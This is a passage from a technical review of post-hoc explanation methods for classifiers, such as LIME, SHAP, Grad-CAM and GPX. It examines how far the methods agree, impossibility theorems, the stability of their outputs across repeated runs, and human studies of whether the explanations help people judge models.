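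Even so, the methods disagreed considerably. For a network that classifies news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. On photographs, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.001 over single pixels. But LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that fits a weighted sum much as LIME does, had a rank correlation of 0.90 on superpixels. Both worked by removing patches from the same set, so they could also share the same mistakes. Krishna and colleagues did not measure Grad-CAM.

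Practitioners were shown pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Occlusion and SHAP measure different things, so there is often no need to choose between them. For the review "not good", occlusion gives "good" a score of −0.2, which is the word's effect when "not" is present. SHAP gives it +0.1, the average of its effects with and without "not". The occlusion score is the right one for someone who wants to know how removing "good" from this review would change the classifier's output.

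Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and four other methods can all be written as fitting a linear model to the black box. The methods differ in where they fit the linear model and how they measure its error. LIME and KernelSHAP both use inputs with parts switched off, but weight them differently. A plain gradient describes a vanishingly small region around the input, while integrated gradients covers the line from a blank input to the real one.

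They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let f be the black box and G the family of simple models used to explain it. The distance d(f, G) is the largest error that the best member of G makes anywhere. However well an explanation fits f in one region, there is always another region where its largest error is at least d(f, G). So if no linear model can match the black box everywhere, no linear explanation can be best in all regions. The proof constructs the second region specifically to make the explanation fail, so it may not be one that anyone cares about.

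Han and colleagues suggest choosing a method that would recover the black box exactly if the black box were itself a simple model. This is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation of a deep network. A user still has to decide which changes to the input matter and check that the explanation fits the classifier's behavior under those changes. If a LIME explanation fits poorly on LIME's own perturbations, the fact that SHAP uses different ones doesn't excuse it.

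Grad-CAM falls outside this framework, so different regions alone can't explain a mismatch between Grad-CAM and LIME. Han and colleagues don't cover GPX, but it resembles C-LIME, one of their eight methods. Both use Gaussian noise around the input, but C-LIME fits a linear model instead of a formula.

### What the impossibility results prove

Some researchers have gone further and proved that certain explanations cannot answer certain questions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods that give each feature a score, φ_j. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input x and its average output over a set of baseline inputs X:

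Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − average of f(X)

SHAP is complete. For "not good", it gives "good" +0.1 and "not" −0.5, which add up to −0.4, the difference between the classifier's output for the phrase (0.1) and for the empty review (0.5). The theorem also requires a method to be linear, which means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

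Scores that satisfy completeness can still fail to show how a prediction would change if a feature changed. Suppose two models estimate the chance of getting a loan from income alone, and both give 0 at the baseline, an income of zero. In the first model, the chance rises steadily with income and passes 0.6 at 50,000. In the second, it peaks at 0.8 at an income of 40,000 and then falls, passing 0.6 at 50,000. Because income is the only feature, completeness gives it a score of +0.6 in both models for an applicant who earns 50,000. Earning a little more would raise the applicant's chance under the first model and lower it under the second, but the applicant can't tell from the score which model the bank uses.

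Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with any number of features. They treat the user's question as a test with two possible answers, such as whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Its sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed rates of correct answers in the two cases. For any test based only on the scores of a complete and linear method,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

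and guessing already achieves a total of 1.

The theorem covers SHAP and integrated gradients. It assumes that the black box could be any of a wide range of functions, including ones that bend sharply away from the input, as neural networks can. It describes the worst case, so SHAP scores can still be informative if the model is known to be close to linear. But Bilodeau and colleagues show that even in one family of simple curves, the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models.

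LIME is not covered because its weights don't have to add up in this way. With the narrow kernel in the "not good" example, they total −0.8 instead of −0.4. Grad-CAM is not covered either, because its map doesn't have to add up to the class score.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and plain gradients in their experiments. They trained ten networks for each of five tables and three sets of images, and found the right answers by changing one feature at a time and rerunning the network. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients were sometimes much better than guessing on tables, but not on images. Their version of LIME added Gaussian noise to single pixels and took only 100 samples, although even the smallest images had 784 pixels, so the image result is weak evidence about LIME with superpixels.

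They recommend asking the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters near an input, a user can change it by random amounts and see whether the output moves. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least 0.01 when the feature moves by up to 0.05. By their formula, n runs detect it with probability

1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01 / 0.05)^n

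which is 92% for five runs. The cost grows quickly when features have to change together, and for ten features they estimate about 20,000 runs.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give a broader result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They count an explanation as informative only if it narrows the functions that could have produced the prediction to a less complex group, where complexity measures how well the group can fit random noise. A gradient fails this test if the black box could be any differentiable function, because it gives only the slope at one point and the function can still take almost any value a tiny distance away.

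Günther and colleagues treat LIME as an approximate gradient, but their proof uses the exact gradient. The released LIME software samples a much wider region, so the result applies to it only loosely. They also show that gradient explanations can become informative if the developer guarantees that the model's output never changes or bends too sharply, or that the explanation holds throughout a stated region. LIME's R² provides some of this information because it describes the fit over many points, but it guarantees nothing about points LIME did not sample. People can also deliberately build models that yield misleading explanations.

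In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a result about the overall importance of features across retrained models, not their importance to a single prediction. Suppose income and debt ratio are so closely correlated that a model can use either. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and the next may produce one that relies mainly on debt ratio. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it can't also be stable. The only way to avoid this conflict is to stop ranking the two features against each other, for example by averaging over many models and reporting a tie.

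Caraker and colleagues use "complete" to mean that a method ranks every pair of features, which has nothing to do with scores adding up. They also say Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP has both properties. Caraker and colleagues' own theorem doesn't rule out a faithful explanation of a single prediction by one fixed model. An applicant refused by that model needs to know what that model relied on, and an average over 25 other models could give the wrong answer.

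## Would a second run give the same explanation?

Stability is much easier to test than faithfulness, because anyone can run an explainer again and compare the results. An explanation can change because the explainer uses random numbers, someone chose different settings, or the input changed slightly. A method can be stable under one of these conditions but not another.

Ortigossa, Dias and colleagues (2024), in *T-Explainer*, tested repeated runs and small input changes separately, on a neural network with four inputs. SHAP returned the same scores on every run, but when they altered the input slightly, its scores changed on average by about 39 times as much as the input, in relative terms. LIME's weights varied between runs and, by the same measure, changed 127 times as much as the input. Scores close to zero inflate these ratios, so the ratios are more useful for comparing methods than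 as absolute figures. Even so, an explainer with no randomness can give two nearly identical applicants quite different explanations.

### How random sampling moves LIME's weights

LIME's perturbations are a random sample, so its weights vary between runs, and halving that spread takes four times as many perturbed copies of the picture. Suppose two superpixels would have weights of 0.10 and 0.09 with unlimited copies, and the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. If all copies count about equally and each superpixel appears in half of them, the weaker superpixel will get the larger weight in about 29% of runs with 1,000 copies, about 13% with 4,000, and about 1% with 16,000.

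Limiting the explanation to K features makes the noise more visible, since a tiny change in a weight can push a feature off the list. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) explained one random forest prediction on breast cancer data 100 times, with 1,000 perturbations per run. Each explanation listed five features, but only three appeared consistently.

More copies also take more time. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) found in *BayLIME* that a 20-second limit allowed only about 100 copies for an Inception prediction. Three runs on the same photograph of a Bernese mountain dog then highlighted noticeably different patches. Smaller patches make the problem worse because there are more of them. In Garreau and Mardaoui's proof that LIME's weights settle, doubling the number of patches multiplies the required number of copies by at least 128, although in practice LIME needs far fewer copies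 than the proof requires.

### What more samples cannot cure

More perturbations bring LIME's weights closer to those its settings imply, even if those settings are wrong for the question. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) identified three sources of uncertainty in LIME: random sampling, the choice of settings, and differences between inputs in how credible the explanations make the model look.

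They created data with eight features and used a decision tree to divide it into six regions. In each region, three features determined the class. They then trained a random forest and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. In three regions, LIME mostly picked the features that divided the data and missed those that mattered locally. For one of these points, LIME found the three local features when the spread of its samples was reduced to a tenth. Drawing more samples at the original spread would only have made LIME pick the wrong features more consistently.

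Zhang and colleagues also ran LIME 50 times on a forest that imitated the COMPAS risk scores. The same five features, including race and age, kept appearing, which was part of the reason the researchers considered the explanations trustworthy. But agreement between runs only shows that there was little sampling noise.

A user can make repeated LIME runs agree exactly by fixing the seed of the random number generator. LIME then uses the same perturbations and returns the same weights each time. The sampling error is as large as before, but the user can no longer see it by comparing runs.

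### How stable LIME was in recent tests

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured stability between runs as the average cosine similarity over all pairs of repeated explanations. The similarity is 1 if two lists of weights are proportional and 0 if they have no features in common. LIME scored between 0.980 and 0.999 on their eight data sets.

The largest weights dominate these scores, so two runs can score high even when they disagree about the smaller weights. Suppose one run gives four features weights of 0.50, 0.10, 0.05 and 0, and the next gives them 0.50, 0, 0.05 and 0.10. The cosine similarity is 0.96, even though the second most important feature in each run has zero weight in the other.

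The Jaccard index is stricter about such changes. It divides the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one of them, so two lists of five that share four features score 0.67. In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) used it to compare the top five features before and after adding a little noise to a row of data. LIME averaged 0.878 over 18 combinations of data set and neural network.

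The worst score was 0.311, for a network trained on Covertype, which has 54 columns. LIME's surrogate had an R² of only 0.026 in that case, so its weights had very little to do with the network's behaviour. Car Evaluation has only six columns, so two random lists of five columns would score 0.72 on average. The results may also include noise between runs, if LIME drew new perturbations for the altered row.

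### Four remedies and what they give up

*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) replaces LIME's random perturbations with real training data. It sorts the training rows into groups by repeatedly merging the most similar ones. It then finds the row nearest to the input and fits a linear surrogate to the model's outputs for that row's group. Zafar and Khan ran both methods ten times on one test case for each of six models. On average, LIME's lists differed by 9% to 58%, measured as 1 minus the Jaccard index, while DLIME's were always the same.

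DLIME gives up much of LIME's locality. It split each of Zafar and Khan's three medical data sets into two groups, so an average "neighbourhood" contained half the training data. The hepatitis data had only 64 training rows to split. In Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's tests, DLIME scored a perfect 1.000 for stability, but its average R² was 0.48, slightly below LIME's 0.51. On all eight data sets, it also gave neighbouring rows less similar explanations than LIME did, perhaps because some neighbours fell into different groups.

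S-LIME keeps the random perturbations but tests whether there are enough of them. At each step, LIME's Lasso adds the feature that correlates most strongly with the surrogate's remaining errors. S-LIME compares the two strongest candidates, with correlations ĉ₁ and ĉ₂, and accepts the leader only if

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z × √(2s² / n)

where n is the number of perturbations, s² is the variance of the difference for a single perturbation, and Z sets the level of confidence (1.64 for 95%). The 2 allows for the noise in a repeat run. If the gap is half the required size, S-LIME increases the number of perturbations fourfold and starts again.

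On the breast cancer prediction, this raised the average Jaccard index of the five-feature lists from 0.59 to 0.85. The remaining disagreement was over fifth place, where two features had nearly the same effect. Zhou and colleagues also explained a network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs. For two patients, the index rose from 0.26 to 1.00 and from 0.18 to 0.78.

S-LIME is slower than LIME because it could use up to 100,000 perturbations for the sepsis network, compared with LIME's 1,000. When two features matter equally, S-LIME reaches its perturbation limit trying to rank them, and reporting a tie would be more informative. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a linear model with a few features may not suit such a network, in which case S-LIME's list could still be misleading even if it is consistent across runs.

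BayLIME combines the new sample with prior knowledge, which might come from explanations of similar inputs or from another explanation method. For a single standardised column, with the same kernel weight w for every perturbation, its weight is

(λ × prior + αwn × sample estimate) / (λ + αwn)

Here λ expresses confidence in the prior as a number of earlier observations, and α is higher when the outputs lie closer to a straight line. Suppose λ is 150, αwn is 50 and the prior is 0.30. If two LIME runs estimate the weight as 0.10 and 0.50, BayLIME returns 0.25 and 0.35, so the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.10.

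But a wrong prior can make BayLIME consistently wrong. If the correct weight is −0.10 and two runs estimate −0.20 and 0, BayLIME returns 0.175 and 0.225, which are close to each other but have the wrong sign. If Grad-CAM supplied the prior, later agreement between BayLIME and Grad-CAM would also no longer be independent evidence. When Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested BayLIME without prior knowledge, it was less stable than LIME on all eight data sets, so the benefit seems to depend on having a good prior.

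GLIME changes where the perturbed copies are sampled. LIME samples widely and then gives distant copies little weight. With a kernel width of 0.1, a picture that has lost half its superpixels has a weight of about 0.01. If most copies count for so little, the penalty on large coefficients in LIME's final regression can dominate and pull every coefficient towards zero. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) bound the number of copies LIME needs. Their bound rises steeply as the kernel narrows, much like Garreau and Mardaoui's.

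GLIME builds the kernel into the sampling, so most copies are close to the input. But each new kernel width requires new copies and new runs of the model, whereas LIME can reweight the old copies. The gains were also small in these tests. GLIME was more stable between runs than LIME on only two of Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's eight data sets, and Khadka and colleagues gave it an average of 0.903 for small input changes, compared with LIME's 0.878.

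### Two formulas with the same error

GPX draws a random noise set and then runs a random search on it. Even if two runs use the same noise set, they start with different formulas and combine them differently, so they may finish with different formulas that fit equally well.

For example, if the forest ignores the pupil–teacher ratio near the second Boston house, a formula that uses the ratio can fit as well as one that replaces it with a slightly wrong constant. The price rises with the ratio only in the first formula.

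LIME explanations are easy to compare because each feature has one weight, so a user can subtract one list of weights from the other. Formulas are harder to compare because they can look different and still agree. Near x = 2, for example, x² and 4x − 4 have almost the same values and slopes. Comparing the text of the formulas would exaggerate this difference, while comparing their errors would miss the disagreement about the house. Comparing the variables they use would miss a slope that changed sign. It is better to calculate each formula's slopes at several points near the input, multiply each slope by the spread of the noise in that variable, and compare the results.

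The GPX benchmark contains no figure for variation between runs. The nearest evidence comes from NDT-LIME, a LIME variant that uses a neural decision tree. Its stability was 0.816 on Digits and 0.931 on Covertype, compared with 0.980 and 0.984 for LIME. Flexibility alone can't explain the lower scores, because ordinary decision trees scored 0.961 and 0.983. Training the neural tree adds randomness, as does GPX's search, so GPX's formulas may vary at least as much.

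Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that some variation between runs can help, because it gives more chances of finding a faithful explanation. It helps only if the user compares several runs. With GPX, this takes fairly little computation because all the runs can share one noise set.

### Grad-CAM on compressed pictures

Grad-CAM uses no random numbers, so it gives the same map every time for the same network, picture, class and layer, apart from rounding differences on some hardware. A repeatable map can still be wrong, as in the test by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, where every repeat would have highlighted the same strip, which the network could not use.

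Small changes to the picture can alter the map, and the rescaling step can exaggerate the difference. Suppose three cells have totals of 10, 4 and 3, and compressing the picture lowers the first to 5. After rescaling, the other two cells look twice as bright, although their totals have not changed.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues) tested this on about 2,000 pictures of skin lesions. The researchers lowered the contrast, applied JPEG compression or added speckle noise, which makes a picture grainy. The table shows the average structural similarity (SSIM) between the Grad-CAM maps before and after each change, where 1 means identical. The network's accuracy on the altered pictures is in brackets.

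| Network | Accuracy on original pictures | Lower contrast | JPEG compression | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.91 | 0.92 (0.90) | 0.71 (0.77) | 0.68 (0.73) |
| DenseNet121 | 0.92 | 0.92 (0.91) | 0.64 (0.74) | 0.64 (0.75) |
| VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.86 (0.91) | 0.60 (0.73) | 0.55 (0.72) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.93 | 0.60 (0.93) | 0.45 (0.83) | 0.38 (0.75) |

Compression and speckle noise also made the networks less accurate, so some of the maps should have changed because the network's answer had changed. The contrast results are easier to interpret because ConvNeXt was as accurate as before, but its maps had an SSIM of only 0.60. This isn't necessarily a fault in Grad-CAM, since the network may have reached the same answer from different evidence. Grad-CAM++ had a higher SSIM than Grad-CAM in 11 of the 12 combinations.

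Repetto and colleagues also altered 100 of the pictures, searching for changes that would alter the map but keep the predicted class. No pixel value changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, yet the SSIM of the Grad-CAM maps fell to 0.53 for ResNet50 and 0.33 for ConvNeXt. The result shows that a map can change greatly while the prediction stays the same, though ordinary compression is unlikely to change maps this much without also changing some predictions. A user can check a particular picture by saving it at several levels of compression, discarding any version that changes the prediction, and comparing the remaining maps.

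## Do people judge classifiers better with these explanations?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on people in 2016, using classifiers they knew to be faulty. For the best-known test, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using only 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

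Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mislabeled a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, then answered them again after seeing LIME explanations of the same predictions.

| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
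| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These are large changes for such a small group. But no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and being asked the same question again may itself make people look more carefully. The test also didn't include a good classifier, so explanations that made people distrust every classifier would also have lowered trust.

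### Classifiers that read the headers

Another test used messages from online discussion groups about Christianity and atheism. One classifier learned from the original messages and relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The researchers trained a second classifier after removing many of these misleading words by hand.

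| Classifier | Accuracy on test messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The new pages were split equally between the two topics, so guessing would have been right about half the time, and the original classifier did little better. Anyone choosing a classifier by the usual test accuracy would have picked that one.

Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers which classifier would do better in the real world. The workers knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each compared explanations of at most six messages, with at most six words per explanation, and 100 workers took each of the four versions of the test. Workers were good at finding the better classifier in every version. They did better with LIME than with a simpler method that removes the most influential words one by one, and better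 when the software chose messages whose explanations covered many important words without much repetition.

This was partly because the fault was easy to spot. People can see that "Host" has little to do with atheism without understanding a classifier. If the bad classifier had relied on religious words that happened to be common in only one discussion group, the choice would have been much harder.

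The researchers then asked workers to improve the original classifier by crossing out words it shouldn't use. Ten people each marked words in explanations of ten messages, and the researchers retrained the classifier once for each person, without the words that person had marked. Five new people worked on each of these ten classifiers, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers. The whole process took just under 11 minutes of work per classifier and removed about 200 words. Accuracy on the new web pages rose.

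This experiment is better evidence than a rating of trust because it measured how well the classifier worked. But it had no comparison group that crossed out words from a plain list of the vocabulary. Such a group might also have removed "Posting" and "Host".

### Grad-CAM's first tests

The first human tests by Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM, which adds pixel detail, so they provide little evidence about the plain heat map. In one test, 43 online workers saw explanations of photographs containing two kinds of object and had to say which of the two each explanation showed. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. This is a clear improvement, but random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

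In the other test, 54 workers compared explanations from two networks, AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16. Both networks had given the same correct answer for every picture, so the workers could judge them only by the explanations. They rated the networks' relative reliability on a scale from −2 to 2, where 1 meant that VGG-16 was slightly more reliable and 2 meant clearly more reliable. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

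With both methods, workers favoured the more accurate network. However, both methods failed the weight-scrambling test, so they are a questionable basis for judging a network. The workers may have preferred the more accurate network only because its pictures were clearer. A fairer test would include pairs in which the less accurate network had the clearer pictures.

Selvaraju and colleagues also used plain Grad-CAM themselves to find a fault in a classifier. They had trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. The heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, accuracy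 on a balanced test rose from 82% to 90%.

This is a useful example of debugging, but it had no participants and didn't compare debugging with and without heat maps. Counting the men and women in the training pictures would also have revealed the imbalance, but not whether the network used it. The heat maps alone couldn't show that the network was using gender, since a highlighted face could equally mean it was using glasses or a surgical mask, so the evidence for that came from the pattern of its mistakes.

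### Predicting the model's answers

People's trust in a classifier is a poor measure of whether they understand it. In the LEGO survey, for instance, most people preferred Grad-CAM without knowing which brick the network had predicted. Later researchers often used a stricter test called simulation, in which people predict the model's output.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran such tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one version, the students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then guessed its answers for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and guessed again. In the other version, they saw an input and the model's answer, then guessed its answer for an altered copy of the input. Correct and incorrect predictions were equally common, so a student who always gave the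 true answer would do no better than chance.

The table shows the change in accuracy once students had seen LIME explanations, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Data | Average accuracy before explanations | Change with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes above or below $50,000 (table) | 70.7% | +11.25 (±8.83) |
| Film reviews (text) | 62.7% | +0.99 (±9.58) |

Of the ten combinations of method and data, only LIME on the income table gave a statistically significant result. Its p-value was 0.014, but with ten independent comparisons there is about a 13% chance that at least one would look this good by luck. A combined explanation, which included LIME and three other methods, raised accuracy on the same table by only 0.33 points. Either the extra material obscured what was useful in LIME, or part of LIME's gain was luck.

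LIME may work better on tables because every row has the same columns. A student who learns that more education raises the prediction can apply this to the next person, whereas the words in one film review may not appear in the next. In one case, LIME gave five words weights below 0.04 each and set the surrogate's constant at 0.91, which suggested that no single word mattered much. But changing three of those words turned the prediction from positive to negative.

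The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but these ratings did not reliably predict whether the students then answered correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so the ratings could be slightly useful or not useful at all.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the students with a machine-learning program. After 16 training examples, the program predicted the income model's answers with 94.2% accuracy when it had LIME explanations and 82.3% when it didn't. For people, the figures were 81.9% and 70.7%. The gap between the program and people is weak evidence that people missed much of the information in LIME's explanations, because the program also received the explanation of each input it was tested on. Adding up the weights in a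 LIME explanation approximates the model's output, so the explanation can nearly reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by testing students on inputs whose explanations they had not seen.

### Knowing where to look, but not what to look for

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people for simulation tests with images. Each person learned from three sets of five examples and, after each set, predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures shown without explanations. Some people saw Grad-CAM maps with their examples and others saw no maps. A control group saw maps that marked the eye-catching parts of a picture regardless of the network, in case any heat map made people pay more attention.

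The first of three tasks repeated the husky and wolf problem with a similar biased network. In the second, people had to work out how a network distinguished two plant families by their leaves. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds.

| Task | No explanation | Control map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% |
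| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 82.6% |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM was the best of six methods on the huskies and wolves, which supports the original LIME result with a better design and a different explainer. Its gain on the leaves was not statistically significant, but three other methods had significant gains there. None of the six methods helped on the foxes.

Colin and colleagues think the reason is that heat maps show where the evidence is but not what it is. Once a map highlights the snow, the rule "snow means wolf" is obvious. But both kinds of fox have ears, so if a map highlights an ear, the viewer still has to work out whether the network responds to its length, shape or colour. In line with this, the methods helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike.

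This explanation fits the results well, but the three tasks also differed in other ways. The fox task used a network trained on a large general collection of photographs, and its mistakes may not have followed any simple rule that people could learn from 15 examples. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by building a simple rule about ear shape into a network and testing whether heat maps help people find it.

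Earlier tests also had mixed results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes one test in which heat maps did not help people predict a model's answers to questions about pictures, and another in which heat maps did not affect people's trust in a model that guesses ages.

### Catching wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could tell if a model's answer was right, which is different from predicting what the model would answer. The study used pictures of birds, which most people can't identify by species, and left out the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. Each test recruited 50 online workers.

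When workers saw one prediction at a time with its Grad-CAM map, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Suppose a network is right about 80 birds out of 100. At these rates, workers would accept about 58 correct predictions and 13 wrong ones, so 81% of the predictions they accepted would be correct, compared with 80% if they accepted every prediction.

These figures show that the heat maps gave people little help in telling correct predictions from wrong ones. They don't prove that the maps caused people to believe wrong predictions, because there was no comparison group without explanations. Without species names or heat maps, such a group would have had nothing to judge.

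In a second test, workers saw four possible classes for the same picture, each with its own heat map, and had to choose the correct class. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network's first choice was correct, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

This test is demanding because a network that is wrong has given the correct bird a lower score than another one, so a heat map that reflects the network's reasoning need not make the correct bird look best. Grad-CAM's rescaling makes the test harder by hiding how weak the evidence for a class is. A map may still expose a mistake if it highlights a branch instead of the bird, but a network that mistakes one bird for another may well be using the right part of the image.

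People still liked having explanations. On average across the methods tested, participants said they would choose a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk task, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one. The bird tests suggest that they would be giving up accuracy for explanations that rarely helped them catch mistakes.

### Flaws nobody has mentioned

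In the husky test, participants could suspect snow from two of the classifier's mistakes before they saw LIME's explanations. An engineer checking a new model may have no such clue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Some dog-breed classifiers in the study relied on an artefact that the researchers had added to the training pictures, such as a small tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers told only one of the two groups of participants about possible artefacts in advance.

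Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier. Without explanations, the median rating for the faulty classifiers was 4. Heat maps from SmoothGrad lowered it to 3, whether or not people knew about the artefacts, which suggests some doubt but not clear rejection. The median fell to 2, a rejection, only among people who knew about the artefacts and used TCAV, which measures how much a model relies on a concept the user names.

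The study did not test LIME or Grad-CAM, so they might do better or worse. But they would share part of the problem, because an explanation of a picture without a tag can't highlight the tag. A user has to come across a picture with a tag first. Adebayo and colleagues advise testing a suspected cue on pictures that contain it, and explaining the class the cue is thought to favour. The students in the husky test saw such a picture, a husky on snow that the classifier had called a wolf.

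These explanations can also cause false alarms. On X-rays of hands, four gradient-based methods tended to highlight a hospital tag even when the network didn't rely on it. A user who suspects the network relies on the tag should therefore check whether removing it changes the prediction.

### Heat maps for doctors

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared heat maps with outlines drawn by radiologists. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to measure how closely experts agree. The researchers counted only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding.

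Grad-CAM was generally the best of seven methods, but its overlap with the reference was on average about a quarter lower than the second group's. It was 76% lower for lung lesions but 56% higher for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places, as expected from its coarse grid.

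Accurate detection did not guarantee a good map. The network had a 96.9% chance of ranking an X-ray with a support device, such as a tube or wire, above one without, but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device only 36% of the time. A network might detect a tube partly from signs elsewhere in the picture, and Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a poor map comes from the network or the explanation method.

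The comparison measures plausibility, and no doctor used the heat maps to make a diagnosis. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* comes closer to testing their use in diagnosis. Three radiologists read 912 lung scans, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster.

That would reduce the errors from about 30 scans to one, but the radiologists always saw the heat maps on their second reading. They may read a scan faster and more accurately the second time anyway. A heat map over a suspected tumour also shows them what the model has found, so the benefit may come from the model's answer rather than the explanation. A better study would give half the readers the heat maps first and include a group that saw only the model's answer.

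Some medical studies measure only whether a map looks right. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians gave 100 Grad-CAM maps an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 maps came from correct predictions, so the score can't show whether the maps would help a clinician notice a wrong prediction.

### Does a more accurate explanation help more?

Colin and colleagues compared six methods and found no evidence that more faithful explanations helped people understand a model better. If anything, the methods with better deletion scores were slightly less useful. But the methods also differed in how detailed and readable their maps were, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

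Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, controlled how correct the explanations were. They simulated an AI that sorted line graphs into two classes according to a pattern in one part of each graph. Because they had set the rule, they knew which part mattered and could draw highlights that overlapped it by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The graphs had no real-world meaning, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each of the 200 participants saw highlights of only one accuracy level, practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

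People predicted less accurately at 70% than at 100%, but a further drop to 55% made no difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Small improvements in an explainer's faithfulness may therefore make no difference to its users, although these highlights were artificial and did not come from LIME or Grad-CAM.

More surprisingly, even perfectly correct highlights helped only some people. Many never did much better than chance, and less accurate highlights mainly reduced the number who worked out how to predict the AI. This fits the explanation of the fox results, since a highlight shows which part of the graph matters but the viewer still has to find the pattern in it. Some people who predicted well still described the wrong pattern afterwards, so someone can score well on a simulation test without being able to say what the model is doing.

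People's own ratings were no more reliable as a guide. The ratings correlated with accurate predictions only when the highlights were fully correct, and a user of LIME or Grad-CAM normally cannot know whether the highlights are correct.

### Formulas and their readers

None of these studies included GPX, and the GPX benchmark had no human participants. GPX's formulas may be easier to use in a simulation test than a heat map, because a reader can put in new numbers and calculate an answer. But the test would then partly measure arithmetic, and someone could calculate every answer correctly without noticing which variables matter.

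The formula for the diabetes patient would make a good test case, because its body mass index term looks important but hardly changes the result. A study could ask people which change to the patient's data would move the black box's prediction most, then check their answers by making each change and running the black box again. Some people would see the formula, some a LIME explanation, and some only the prediction. Comparing the groups' answers would show whether the formula helped.
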